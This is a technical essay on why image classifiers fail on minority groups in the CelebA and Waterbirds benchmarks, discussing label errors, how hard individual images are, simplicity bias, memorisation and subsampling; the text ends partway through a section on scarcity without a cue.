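From his error rates, Lingenfelter estimated that 34.3% of CelebA's images have at least one wrong label among the seven attributes. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) gives a similar figure, at least one third of all images. Lingenfelter's seven attributes didn't include hair colour, so the 34.3% excludes errors in blond-hair labels.

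Cleanlab, a company that makes software for finding wrong labels, says in its post *Automatic Error Detection for Image/Text Tagging and Multi-label Datasets* that running the software on CelebA reveals around 30,000 mislabelled images. In the research behind the post, *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) instead got this number by carefully checking 100 randomly chosen images, of which they judged 15 to be mislabelled, and scaling the 15% up to the full dataset. With a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 18,000 to 48,000.

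Their algorithm trains a classifier, runs it on images it was not trained on, and ranks those images by how little probability the classifier gives to the recorded labels. Among the 100 images ranked most suspicious, the team found 67 with wrong labels, about 4.5 times the rate in the random sample. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which images to check first. But the team considered only a few attributes, such as eyeglasses, beards and smiling. Blond hair was not one of them, so the 30,000 figure can't be used to estimate how many hair labels are wrong.

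Speth and Hand (2019), in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, had already proposed an automatic method for finding mislabelled images in CelebA, and tested it by deliberately adding wrong labels. This is a sensible test because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which often follow a pattern, as with the collared shirts.

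### Which hair is blond?

Some labels are plainly wrong, such as "blond" for a man with black hair. Others describe hair whose colour careful people would disagree about. The audits measured this ambiguity better than the outright errors, though they rarely show which kind of hair caused a disagreement.

Dark blond hair is probably the biggest source of ambiguity. The annotators disagreed about brown hair nearly three times as often as about blond hair, and brown with blond is one of the most common double labels. Both findings are consistent with an unclear boundary between the two colours. But Wu and colleagues did not sort the 101 disagreements by cause, so the number that involved dark blond hair is unknown.

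Grey and white hair can look blond in a photograph, and CelebA's grey labels are known to be poor. Wu and colleagues found that 3.8% of the images labelled "not grey" showed grey hair. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 7,000 images of grey-haired people lack the "grey" label. Some of these images may be labelled "blond" instead, though Wu and colleagues did not check this. Just 200 such images of men in the training set would make up 14% of the images there labelled as blond men.

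Lighting can change a hair-colour label even when the hair is the same. Some of the 112 duplicate pairs with different blond labels may differ because one copy is brighter than the other, but the count does not distinguish these from careless errors. None of these audits measured how often a hat, a shaved head or a tight crop hides the hair, or how annotators labelled dyed hair with dark roots. Wu and colleagues solved the visibility problem for mouth labels by adding a third answer, "information not visible", but hair-colour labels still have only two.

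The most important possible explanation for poor accuracy on blond men is that the annotators set a stricter threshold for blond hair on men than on women. People might call a woman's hair blond and the same hair on a man light brown. This is only a suspicion, because none of the audits compared men and women with the same hair.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have identical dark blond hair, and annotators label 700 of the women and 400 of the men as blond. A classifier that ignores gender can match at most 1,100 of the 2,000 labels, by answering "blond" for everyone. A classifier that uses gender can match 1,300 by answering "blond" for the women and "not blond" for the men, but it would be marked wrong on all 400 men labelled blond.

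In this example the classifier relies on gender, and a paired swap would show it. It learned this from the labels as well as from the scarcity of blond men. Collecting more photographs of blond men would not help if the same annotators labelled them. An audit could test for a double standard by relabelling the photographs with only the hair visible and comparing the new labels with the old ones for each gender.

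### Why rare groups collect errors

Even if annotators mislabel men's and women's hair at the same rates, errors will make up a far larger share of the "blond men" group than of the "blond women" group, because so many non-blond men could be labelled blond by mistake.

Suppose annotators wrongly marked 1% of non-blond men as blond. The training set has 66,874 men labelled not blond, so about 670 men would be mislabelled. Only 1,387 men are labelled blond, so nearly half of them would not be blond. The same error rate among the 71,629 non-blond women would mislabel about 720 women, but 22,880 women are labelled blond, so only about 3% of those labels would be wrong.

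In general, let B be the true number of people in the big group (non-blond men) and S the true number in the small group (blond men). Let r be the share of the big group that annotators wrongly put in the small one, and m the share of the small group that they miss. Then the share of wrong labels in the small group is

e = r × B / (r × B + (1 − m) × S).

The denominator of e is the number of people labelled blond, which is 1,387 for men. When errors are uncommon, e is roughly r times the ratio of people labelled non-blond to people labelled blond. That ratio is 48 for men and 3 for women, so the same rate of labelling mistakes makes e about 15 times as large for blond men as for blond women.

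The last two columns of the next table give the highest accuracy that a classifier could reach on each group if it judged every person's hair correctly and the test labels had the same errors.

| Non-blond people wrongly marked blond | Wrong labels among blond men | Wrong labels among blond women | Ceiling, blond men | Ceiling, blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.3% | 95% | 99.7% |
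| 0.3% | 14% | 0.9% | 86% | 99.1% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 1.6% | 76% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 48% | 3.1% | 52% | 96.9% |

At a rate of about 2.1%, every man labelled blond would be a mistake, so the true rate must be lower than that.

Errors in the other direction, where blond men are labelled "not blond", don't affect the score for blond men, but they can still harm training. If 1% of the men labelled "not blond" actually have blond hair, these errors can lower accuracy on that large group by at most one point. But the classifier would train on about 670 blond men labelled "not blond" and 1,387 labelled "blond", so a third of the blond men in its training data would have the wrong label. The same error rate among women would mislabel only 3% of the blond women. Even a classifier that recognised blond hair perfectly would learn to be less sure of the label when the person is a man.

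### How high could accuracy on blond men go?

Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst CelebA group in 2019, and comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 still list it at 88.9% or 89.3%. The highest CelebA score in Bell and colleagues' comparison of methods is 87.78%. The test set contains 180 men labelled blond, and 158 out of 180 is 87.78%, while 160 out of 180 is 88.9%. So each score probably reflects about 20 misclassified photographs of men.

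None of the audits examined those photographs. The classifiers could still gain 11 points on blond men if all 20 labels are right, but nothing if all 20 are wrong. Relabelling the 180 images by hand would probably take an afternoon and would settle much of this uncertainty.

Still, the scores themselves put a limit on plain errors. If the worst group scores 88.9%, every other group scores at least as high, so the classifier answers "blond" for at most 11.1% of the men labelled "not blond". Suppose that a share e of the 180 men labelled blond really look like ordinary non-blond men. The classifier would then agree with the "blond" label on at most 11.1% of these. Even if it were right about all the others, its accuracy on the group could be no higher than

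(1 − e) × 100% + e × 11.1%.

This can reach 88.9% only if e is at most 12.5%, or about 22 men. At that limit, annotators would have wrongly marked about 0.3% of non-blond men as blond. The 1% in the example above is therefore too high for plain errors, and the example does not show that half the men labelled blond in CelebA are not blond.

Sagawa and colleagues' tuned ordinary classifier scored 47.8%, getting about 94 of the 180 men wrong. Plain label errors can account for at most 22 of these, or less than a quarter, so the classifier must have failed on most of the others for some other reason.

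The argument does not work for ambiguous hair. A man with dark blond hair does not look like an ordinary non-blond man, so a classifier may well answer "blond" for him and match a debatable label. Some indirect evidence suggests that such cases are common. Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO classified about 74 more blond men correctly, but its average accuracy was 92.9% instead of 94.9%, a net loss of roughly 400 of the 19,962 test images. It made about six more errors on other images for each additional blond man it classified correctly.

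If the blond men had been easy to tell from everyone else, the classifier could have learned to label them correctly while losing little accuracy on other images. The accuracy it lost suggests that many men labelled "blond" look much like people labelled "not blond". This isn't proof, because reweighting the groups with Group DRO also makes the classifier more likely to label women "blond", and some of the images it newly gets wrong are of women.

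Hair colour is hard for an ordinary classifier to predict even for women, who have plenty of blond examples. Lingenfelter trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on all 40 attributes. The model found 84.8% of the test images labelled blond and missed about 400. Even if it missed all 180 blond men, it missed at least 220 of the 2,480 blond women, or 9%. The low overall frequency of blond hair explains some of these misses, and ambiguous labels may explain others.

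### Objections to the gender label

The groups in CelebA depend on a second label, "male", for which annotators chose one of two answers by looking at a photograph. The label therefore records how a stranger read someone's appearance, which may differ from the person's own gender, and it has no option for people who are neither men nor women. Long or styled hair may also have influenced the annotators, in which case the label depends partly on the same part of the picture as hair colour.

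CelebA did well on Bell and colleagues' technical criteria for benchmarks. Ordinary training leaves large differences between its groups, methods get different scores on it, and it tends to rank methods as similar benchmarks do. But none of the criteria covers whether the attribute is sensible to record, so a good score does not resolve the objection to the gender label.

Their statistic K, which compares a reweighted classifier with an ordinary one, also can't distinguish a classifier's use of gender as a cue from a double standard in the labels. Reweighting makes a classifier more likely to call men blond. This raises K whether the ordinary classifier was less likely to do so because there were few blond men in the training data or because annotators were stricter with men. Bell and colleagues note that K also depends on the quality of the attribute labels.

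Even for someone who accepts the binary label, some of the labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of "male" labels were wrong. Lingenfelter, who checked the labels against the identity of the person shown, found 5 wrong out of 400, or about 1.3%. The error rate for "not male" was 0.5% or less in both audits.

These percentages are small, but the formula for rare groups applies here too. The training set has 68,261 images labelled "male". At Lingenfelter's rate, about 850 of them show women. If 24% of these women were blond, the same share as among all women in the training set, about 210 (15%) of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. At Wu and colleagues' rate, about half would be. Both estimates are probably too high, because the women whom annotators took for men may well have had shorter and darker hair than average.

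Blond women mislabelled as male make the blond male group easier to classify, because a classifier that associates blond hair with women will usually recognise them as blond. Suppose that 15% of the group are women and that an ordinary classifier recognises 90% of them as blond. If its accuracy on the whole group is 47.8%, its accuracy on the men is about 40%.

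## Images that are hard to classify whatever the cue

Plain label errors can explain less than a quarter of the mistakes that Sagawa and colleagues' tuned ordinary classifier made on CelebA's blond men. Some of the other mistakes may be on images that are hard to classify. If a man's hair is very short, in shadow or half under a hat, even a classifier that ignored gender could get its color wrong. A blurred tern poses the same problem in Waterbirds. A model will be less accurate on a minority group that has more than its share of such images, even if the model doesn't use the spurious cue.

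### How researchers measure difficulty

One way to measure how hard an image is to classify is to see how long people need to look at it. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, and asked them to pick each object's name from a list of 50. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. The minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers named the object correctly. Photographs that needed more time tended to show atypical objects, difficult lighting or partly hidden objects. In a laboratory version with 12 people, accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%, so even the hard photographs contained enough information for a careful viewer.

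*How hard can it be?* (2017) measures the difficulty of 11,540 photographs by how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present. Clutter and the size of the object also affect this measure. Mayo and colleagues largely removed these effects by cropping each picture around its object.

Researchers also use neural networks to measure how hard an image is to classify. One measure is the training step after which a network's answer for the image stops changing. Another is the consistency score. Researchers train many networks on different random subsets of the data, and an image's score is the fraction of the networks not trained on it that classify it correctly. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image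 was therefore missing from the training data of about 25 networks, and if 20 of them classified it correctly, its score would be 0.8.

Baldock and colleagues also introduced prediction depth, the layer at which a network settles on its answer. They calculate it as follows:

1. Train a network, then run all the training images through it and store the numbers that each layer produces for each image.
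2. Run the image of interest through the same network. After each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar numbers and record their most common label. Do this for the raw pixels and the final output as well.
3. Compare these labels with the network's final answer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later label agrees with that answer.

Suppose the final answer for a photograph is "waterbird", and the labels, starting with the pixels as layer 0, are landbird, waterbird, landbird, landbird and then waterbird at every later layer. The prediction depth is 4. Layer 1 doesn't count, although its label is also waterbird, because the labels at layers 2 and 3 are landbird.

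Networks were more likely to classify images with a low prediction depth correctly, and usually learned them earlier in training. But prediction depth is based on the network's own answer, which may be wrong. Baldock and colleagues therefore calculated it twice for each image, once with the image in the training data and once without it, and described four extreme cases.

| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Baldock and colleagues' description | Typical images |
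|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Typical members of the class |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Mislabelled or visually confusing images |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Images that resemble two classes |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Corrupted images, rare subtypes |

### Difficulty scores also pick up the cue

Among CIFAR-10's bird pictures, the network classified small garden birds most easily and confused birds against a blue background with aeroplanes. Those birds may be clear to a person. The sky probably made them difficult for the network, so the score measured the effect of a cue as well as the difficulty of the bird.

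Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found the same problem in Waterbirds. They used a common score called EL2N, the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the score is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, and if it gives 20%, the score is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. Removing the backgrounds from the dataset changed the score a great deal for two example images. They also found pairs of images that a network represented as similar, with similar scenery but quite different birds.

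This is also a problem for prediction depth, because it relies on finding similar training images. The images most similar to a waterbird on land may well be landbirds on land, of which the training set has 3,498. A sharp, correctly labelled photograph of a gull in a forest could then fall into the "looks like a different class" category.

Fazla and Hashemi address this by training two networks. The first gives extra weight to images that are already easy for it, so it concentrates on what it learns fastest, which in Waterbirds is mostly the background. The second has the first network's prediction built into its loss, so it gains little from learning the background again and has to use the bird. Summing each image's loss over training gives one difficulty score for the background and another for the bird. Ordinary training on 10% of the training images, selected using these scores, improved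 worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The method assumes that a network learns the cue fastest, but a network may learn the outline of an albatross as quickly as the sea behind it.

### Waterbirds has equally hard birds on both backgrounds

If Sagawa and colleagues assigned the test birds to backgrounds at random, waterbirds on land should be about as hard to recognise as waterbirds on water. Difficulty could then explain why a model does worse on waterbirds than on landbirds, but not why it does much worse on waterbirds on land than on those on water.

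The assignment was probably random, although their paper gives the equal numbers without saying so. The release notes from Sagawa and colleagues mention random choices, but these might concern only the scenes or the validation images. In the released training data, the few land backgrounds among the albatrosses at the start of the list appear at irregular intervals within a species, as they would under random assignment. Anyone can check whether the assignment was random by reading the script.

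Even random assignment leaves small differences. Suppose a model ignores the background and correctly classifies 90% of the 1,284 waterbirds. If the birds are split at random into two groups of 642, the difference between the groups' accuracies has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 × 2/642), or 1.7 percentage points. The standard deviation is largest, at 2.8 points, for a model that gets half the birds right. The gap in Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% run was about 30 points, more than ten times that maximum, so an unlucky split can't explain it.

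Chance has a larger effect on the training set, where only 56 waterbirds are on land. A random choice of 56 from the 1,113 training waterbirds would miss about 13 of the 46 species. When Jo and colleagues changed the mix of species within the minority group, the worst-group accuracy of most methods fell noticeably. This doesn't prove that some species are harder to classify than others, because the models may have done badly on species they had rarely seen on that background.

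Difficulty alone can't produce a gap between backgrounds, but it affects the gap's size. In the odds calculation from the first section, a model that has learned the training proportions answers "waterbird" on land only if the bird's appearance favours that answer by more than 62 to 1. On water, it answers "waterbird" unless the bird's appearance favours "landbird" by more than 5.7 to 1. The background decides the answer only for birds between these two thresholds, so the gap between the two waterbird groups equals the share of waterbirds in that range. If that share is 30%, the gap is 30 points. If sharper photographs or a better network reduced the share to 10%, the gap would shrink to 10 points, even though the model gave the background as much weight as before.

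### Birds that the background hides

Random assignment balances the difficulty of the birds themselves, including any damage from cutting them out. If the outline cuts off a heron-like bill or thin legs, the bird is equally damaged on land and on water. But random assignment can't balance how well a bird stands out from its background, because that depends on the combination of bird and background.

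It is unclear whether forest backgrounds make waterbirds harder to see overall. A brown duck may be hard to see against a forest floor, but many of the waterbirds in the dataset are gulls, terns and albatrosses, whose white or grey feathers should stand out better against dark trees than against surf or a pale sky. The effect of a bad cut-out could also depend on the background. If a strip of the original sea remains around a gull, the strip will be more conspicuous in a forest and might even help the model classify the gull as a waterbird.

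Small birds are probably hard to classify on either background. *Corner Cases* (2025) examines how an object's size and position affect networks trained on ImageNet, and notes that methods for reducing reliance on spurious features are less well understood when size and position vary.

For Waterbirds, these problems are known only from examples, not from counts of how often they occur. The best way to measure them would be to show people the same bird on both backgrounds and time how long they take to find it. Mayo and colleagues' procedure would need to change because its crop around the bird would remove most of the background that might hide it.

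### Blond men may be harder than blond women

The argument from random assignment doesn't apply to CelebA, because Sagawa and colleagues could create more images of the rare groups only for Waterbirds.

Hair colour is probably harder to judge in pictures of men. According to Mulchandani and Kim's *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025), a feature is hard to learn if it appears in few training images, covers a small area, is away from the centre or varies a lot. Short hair covers a small area at the edge of a portrait, and its apparent colour changes with the light. *DDB* (2025), a paper on balancing datasets with generated images, notes that hair length as well as gender may correlate with the blond label. If so, the "male" groups are partly groups of people with short hair, and even a classifier that used only hair could do worse on them because less hair is visible.

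The supplement by Wu and colleagues shows images that are bad for other reasons, including corrupted images, faces covered by heavy paint or masks, and pictures with two faces. They counted 166 unusable images out of 202,599, so the test set's 180 blond men probably include none.

Cropping may matter more. The supplement also shows cropped CelebA images whose necklace and necktie labels look wrong, beside the original photographs, which show more of the person. Sagawa and colleagues' code uses the cropped images. If the annotators saw the originals, some of their labels may depend on details that were cropped out of the classifier's input. The same could be true of hair-colour labels, though the examples don't include any.

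Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measure how much groups differ in difficulty by training a separate model on each group, using the same number of images. They call the difference in test accuracy the estimated disparity. They then train one model on all the groups together and call the difference in accuracy between groups the observed disparity. A ratio of observed to estimated disparity above 1 means that joint training widens the gap.

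One experiment used FairFace, a collection of face photographs, to train classifiers to sort people into nine age ranges. Each racial group had the same number of images and distribution of ages, so neither scarcity nor a link between race and age could cause a gap. Even so, a ResNet-18 did worst on the faces that annotators had labelled black. With one exception, the gap between this group and each of the others was larger after joint training than after separate training. Adding images of black people, until there were about 1.6 times as many as for each other group, made the gaps smaller. Doubling the weight of the existing images of black people also helped, but less. The ages in FairFace are annotators' guesses, so less accurate guesses for one group could have contributed to the gap.

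The same method would work well on CelebA. One classifier could train on 1,387 blond and 1,387 non-blond men, and another on the same numbers of women. Neither could use gender as a cue, because everyone in its training data would have the same gender label. If the men's classifier did worse on men than the women's classifier did on women, either men's hair colour would have to be harder to see or its labels would have to be less consistent.

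### How hard images teach a model to use the cue

Difficulty can also cause networks to rely on cues. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its outputs for landbirds on land. The outputs for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone. This may be partly because a bird without any background looks unlike anything in the training data.

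They also derived a condition for when the cue wins early in training, using a simplified mathematical model of a network. Let β_s be the strength of the cue and β_c the strength of the object, meaning roughly how easily the network can learn each. Let α be the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. The network learns the cue faster if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of images in which the cue is right minus the share in which it is wrong. In Waterbirds, α is 95%, so the factor is 0.9 and the cue outweighs the bird if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong. If so, there is an early period of training when the expected loss is above log 2 (the loss from a coin flip) for every minority image and below log 2 for every majority image, however clear the bird is.

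CelebA doesn't really fit this model, since its non-blond images are split about evenly between men and women. Applying it anyway, with blond women and non-blond men counted as the images where the cue agrees with the label, gives an α of 55%, and the cue would have to be nearly ten times as strong as the hair. Simplicity bias is therefore a less convincing explanation for CelebA than for Waterbirds, unless hair colour is very hard to learn.

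*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a small network trained on the XOR task, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is useful alone. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training can solve this task when the number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of input dimensions. The 2026 paper shows that this many examples is not enough if the data also contains a simple cue that correlates with the label.

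Mulchandani and Kim tested whether a network relies more on a spurious cue when the training images that carry it are hard. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its errors early in training to rank the images of one class by difficulty. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images of that class, trained a new network, and tested it on images of another class with the same line. When the line was on the 100 easiest images, it caused few or no mistakes. When it was on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified a large share of the test images as the class that had the line in training. They ranked the images before adding the line, so it couldn't have affected the difficulty scores.

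The usual loss function helps explain this. During training, it makes an image's influence on the network's output proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. An easy image soon reaches p = 0.99, where 1 − p is 0.01. A hard image at p = 0.5 has 50 times as much influence, and if it has a line on it, the network can quickly reduce the loss on that image by using the line.

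In Waterbirds, a network may therefore learn to use the background from the hard *majority* images. A blurred duck on water adds to the loss until the network learns that water predicts "waterbird", and the network then makes mistakes on ducks in forests. Any mislabelled landbirds on water would push the network the same way. To prevent this, Mulchandani and Kim remove a small set of training images that includes the hard ones with the cue.

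The cue does not have to be common, either. In another of their experiments, a network learned to tell men from women in CelebA. Eyeglasses on 10% of the men and none of the women in the training set were enough to significantly reduce the network's accuracy on women with glasses.

### Hard for which model?

There is good evidence for the objection that a group is hard only for a particular model, not in itself. Bell and Sagun tested models ranging from simple classifiers to large pretrained networks on telling apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with more classes. The models' difficulty rankings always correlated positively, but sometimes only weakly. The distance between classes in the data explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty.

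The effect of joint training also depends on the model. Bell and Sagun built tasks with an easy and a hard group of equal size and no spurious cue. Training on both groups together multiplied the accuracy gap by 1.19 (±0.12) for a ResNet-18 and by 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. LeNet's lower ratio isn't clearly an advantage, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall.

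A network can misclassify an image even when its earlier layers contain enough information to classify it correctly. Baldock and colleagues tested the 100 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given". The full network classified 25% of them correctly, but the most common label among training images with similar layer 4 representations was correct for 98%. They chose these images because the network processed them unusually, so the improvement would be much smaller for ordinary images.

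A relative measure of difficulty is enough to explain one model's gap. We only need to know whether the same network would still do worse on the minority group if it couldn't use the cue, not whether another network would find the group easy.

Human data helps show whether images contain enough information for anyone to classify them correctly. ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took in their homes, is much harder than ImageNet for most networks. Mayo and colleagues found that the two were about equally hard for people, so ObjectNet's extra difficulty comes from the networks, not the pictures. A human measure of difficulty also stays the same when developers replace their models.

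But people and networks only partly agree on which images are hard. Mayo and colleagues used three network measures, including prediction depth and a form of the consistency score, to try to predict whether an image needed a short, medium or long viewing time. The predictions were correct 47.7% of the time. People also use scenery to recognise things, so their answers on Waterbirds could depend on the background too.

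Mayo and colleagues estimate that testing a few hundred images costs hundreds of dollars, so for about that much someone could measure viewing times for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set and for 180 of the blond women. If people needed longer to judge the men's hair, at least part of the gap would come from the pictures. If they judged both equally fast and agreed with the labels equally often, the gap would come from the network or its training data.

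## Too few minority images, in training and in testing

A network can do badly on a group because the training set has few pictures of it, even if those pictures are clear and correctly labelled. Waterbirds, for example, has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Having few test images also makes measured accuracy less reliable. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so a classifier's score on them can be several percentage points away from its true accuracy.

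### Two ways in which 56 images can be too few

The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may be too few to contradict the cue. The training set also has 1,057 waterbirds on water, so a network can classify nearly all waterbirds correctly by the background, and it learns to rely on it. The problem is the proportion. If there were also only 56 waterbirds on water, the 56 on land would be enough to show that the background doesn't indicate the type of bird.

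Fifty-six images may also be too few to generalise from. A network trained on 56 minority images may not recognise a new one that looks a little different, even if there is no spurious cue. The absolute number of images matters here. The shortage is another possible explanation for the failure, besides cue reliance, because the network would fail without using the cue.

A shortage of examples seems an unlikely explanation for the errors on Waterbirds, since a network can learn what a tern looks like from the images of terns on water. The shortage would matter only if that knowledge didn't carry over to forests. In CelebA, blond men may look different from blond women, so photographs of the women may help less in recognizing the men. But CelebA has 1,387 images of blond men, which is more than Waterbirds has of all its waterbirds.

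Yang and colleagues separate four kinds of *subpopulation shift*, meaning a change in the mix of groups between training and testing. They measure spurious correlation from 0, where class and attribute are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other. On their scales for the two kinds of imbalance, 1 means an even split. The numbers below are calculated from the training counts using their formulas.

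| Kind of shift | What is uneven in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with the class | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Attribute imbalance | One value of the attribute is rarer | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Class imbalance | One class is rarer | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Attribute generalisation | A value of the attribute is missing altogether | no | no |

CelebA has a much weaker correlation between class and attribute than Waterbirds and a stronger class imbalance, so remedies that balance the classes should help more on CelebA. The correlation score measures how often class and attribute occur together but, as Bell and colleagues point out, not how easily a network can learn either of them.

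### Large networks memorise the minority images

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on both benchmarks, reweighting the data so that all four groups counted equally. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network, a ResNet-10, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed, turned its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a simple classifier on those features.

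| Model | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every training image | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy rose as the models grew, but accuracy on the worst group fell. The largest models correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. They had memorised the training images, relying on details that don't recur in other pictures of the same group.

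The paper's explanation is that training prefers the solution that memorises the fewest images. It makes this precise for a linear classifier with a great many noise features, which it can use to memorise individual images. Of all the classifiers that fit the training set, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights w, and each memorised image makes the weights larger. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorise only the n_min minority images, so one exists with

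‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ × n_min / σ².

A classifier that uses only the object must memorise a fixed fraction of all n images, namely those in which the object is too unclear to classify, so

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ × n / σ².

The γs are constants and σ² is the size of the noise features. If the minority is small enough compared with the whole training set, the classifier that uses the cue has the smaller weights, and training converges to that classifier.

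In Waterbirds, classifying by background is wrong for only 5% of the training images. By this argument, a network would rely on the bird instead only if the bird let it classify more than about 95% of the training images correctly without memorising any. Blurred birds and wrong labels make that accuracy harder to reach.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the argument on 3,000 synthetic data points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and about 45% for very large ones. In this simulation, the large models failed because of the spurious cue, since they no longer did worse than small ones when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or made the groups equal in size.

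In the simulation, though, a shortage of minority examples was unlikely to matter much, because the groups differed only in the cue and a model could learn everything about the object from the majority. The total also stayed at 3,000, so raising the majority share from 50% to 90% both strengthened the correlation and cut the minority from 1,500 points to 300.

### Throwing away most of the data

*Subsampling* keeps every image in the smallest group and an equal number of randomly chosen images from each of the other groups. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a large network on the subsampled CelebA images, and it reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.4% for the best network trained on all the data with reweighting.

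The success of subsampling is hard to reconcile with the idea that 56 images are too few to generalise from, because subsampling adds no minority images and discards other images that might have made up for the shortage.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling and reweighting with more elaborate methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. They ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

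| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| Reweighting the classes | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
| Subsampling the classes | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Reweighting the groups | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Subsampling the groups | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |

Comparing the two kinds of subsampling on Waterbirds comes close to a controlled experiment, because both leave 56 waterbirds on land and about 56 landbirds on water. Subsampling the classes keeps 1,113 birds of each class, 95% of them on the matching background. Subsampling the groups keeps 56 images of each combination of bird and background, which removes the correlation between the two. The network trained on the subsampled groups scored 89.1% with a tenth as many images, against 82.4% for the network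 trained on the subsampled classes. Removing the correlation therefore raised the score by nearly 7 points with the number of minority images unchanged.

Pretraining on ImageNet is probably why 224 images were enough. A shortage of examples would matter more for a network trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

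According to learning theory, more data should make a classifier better, so the success of subsampling needs an explanation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers one based on extreme values. If a linear classifier fits all its training points and is trained for long enough, its boundary ends up equally far from the nearest points of each class. The boundary's position therefore depends on a few extreme points, and these tend to lie farther out in a larger group.

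Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in every group. On average, the most extreme of 3,498 images will lie about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 56 only about 2.3. If these were two classes measured on one feature, the boundary would move about 0.65 standard deviations towards the small class, and more of that class's new images would fall on the wrong side. When the groups are uneven instead of the classes, the boundary tilts so that the classifier uses the cue. Subsampling all groups to the same size restores the symmetry. If the feature had a hard limit and no tails, the extremes would be nearly the same for large and small groups, and subsampling wouldn't help.

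Chaudhuri and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of ordinarily trained networks, using a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA, though average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 91%. The results were almost the same when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four. So the training data included enough blond men for the network to learn features that could identify most of them, and the errors came mainly from how the last layer combined those features.

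Yang and colleagues tested data balancing on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the main problem was spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. It brought no gain where the main problem was attribute imbalance, meaning that some kinds of example were rare but not tied to a class. In those datasets, balancing the data for the rest of the network raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. Rebalancing existing data therefore does little for a group that a classifier handles badly only because the group is rare.

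### Scarcity without a cue

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) give the clearest evidence that scarcity alone can hurt a classifier. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 images, with no background or other spurious cue involved. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and set aside a fifth of the images for validation. They then added only dogs, only cats, or five cats for every dog, and tested each network on 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs.

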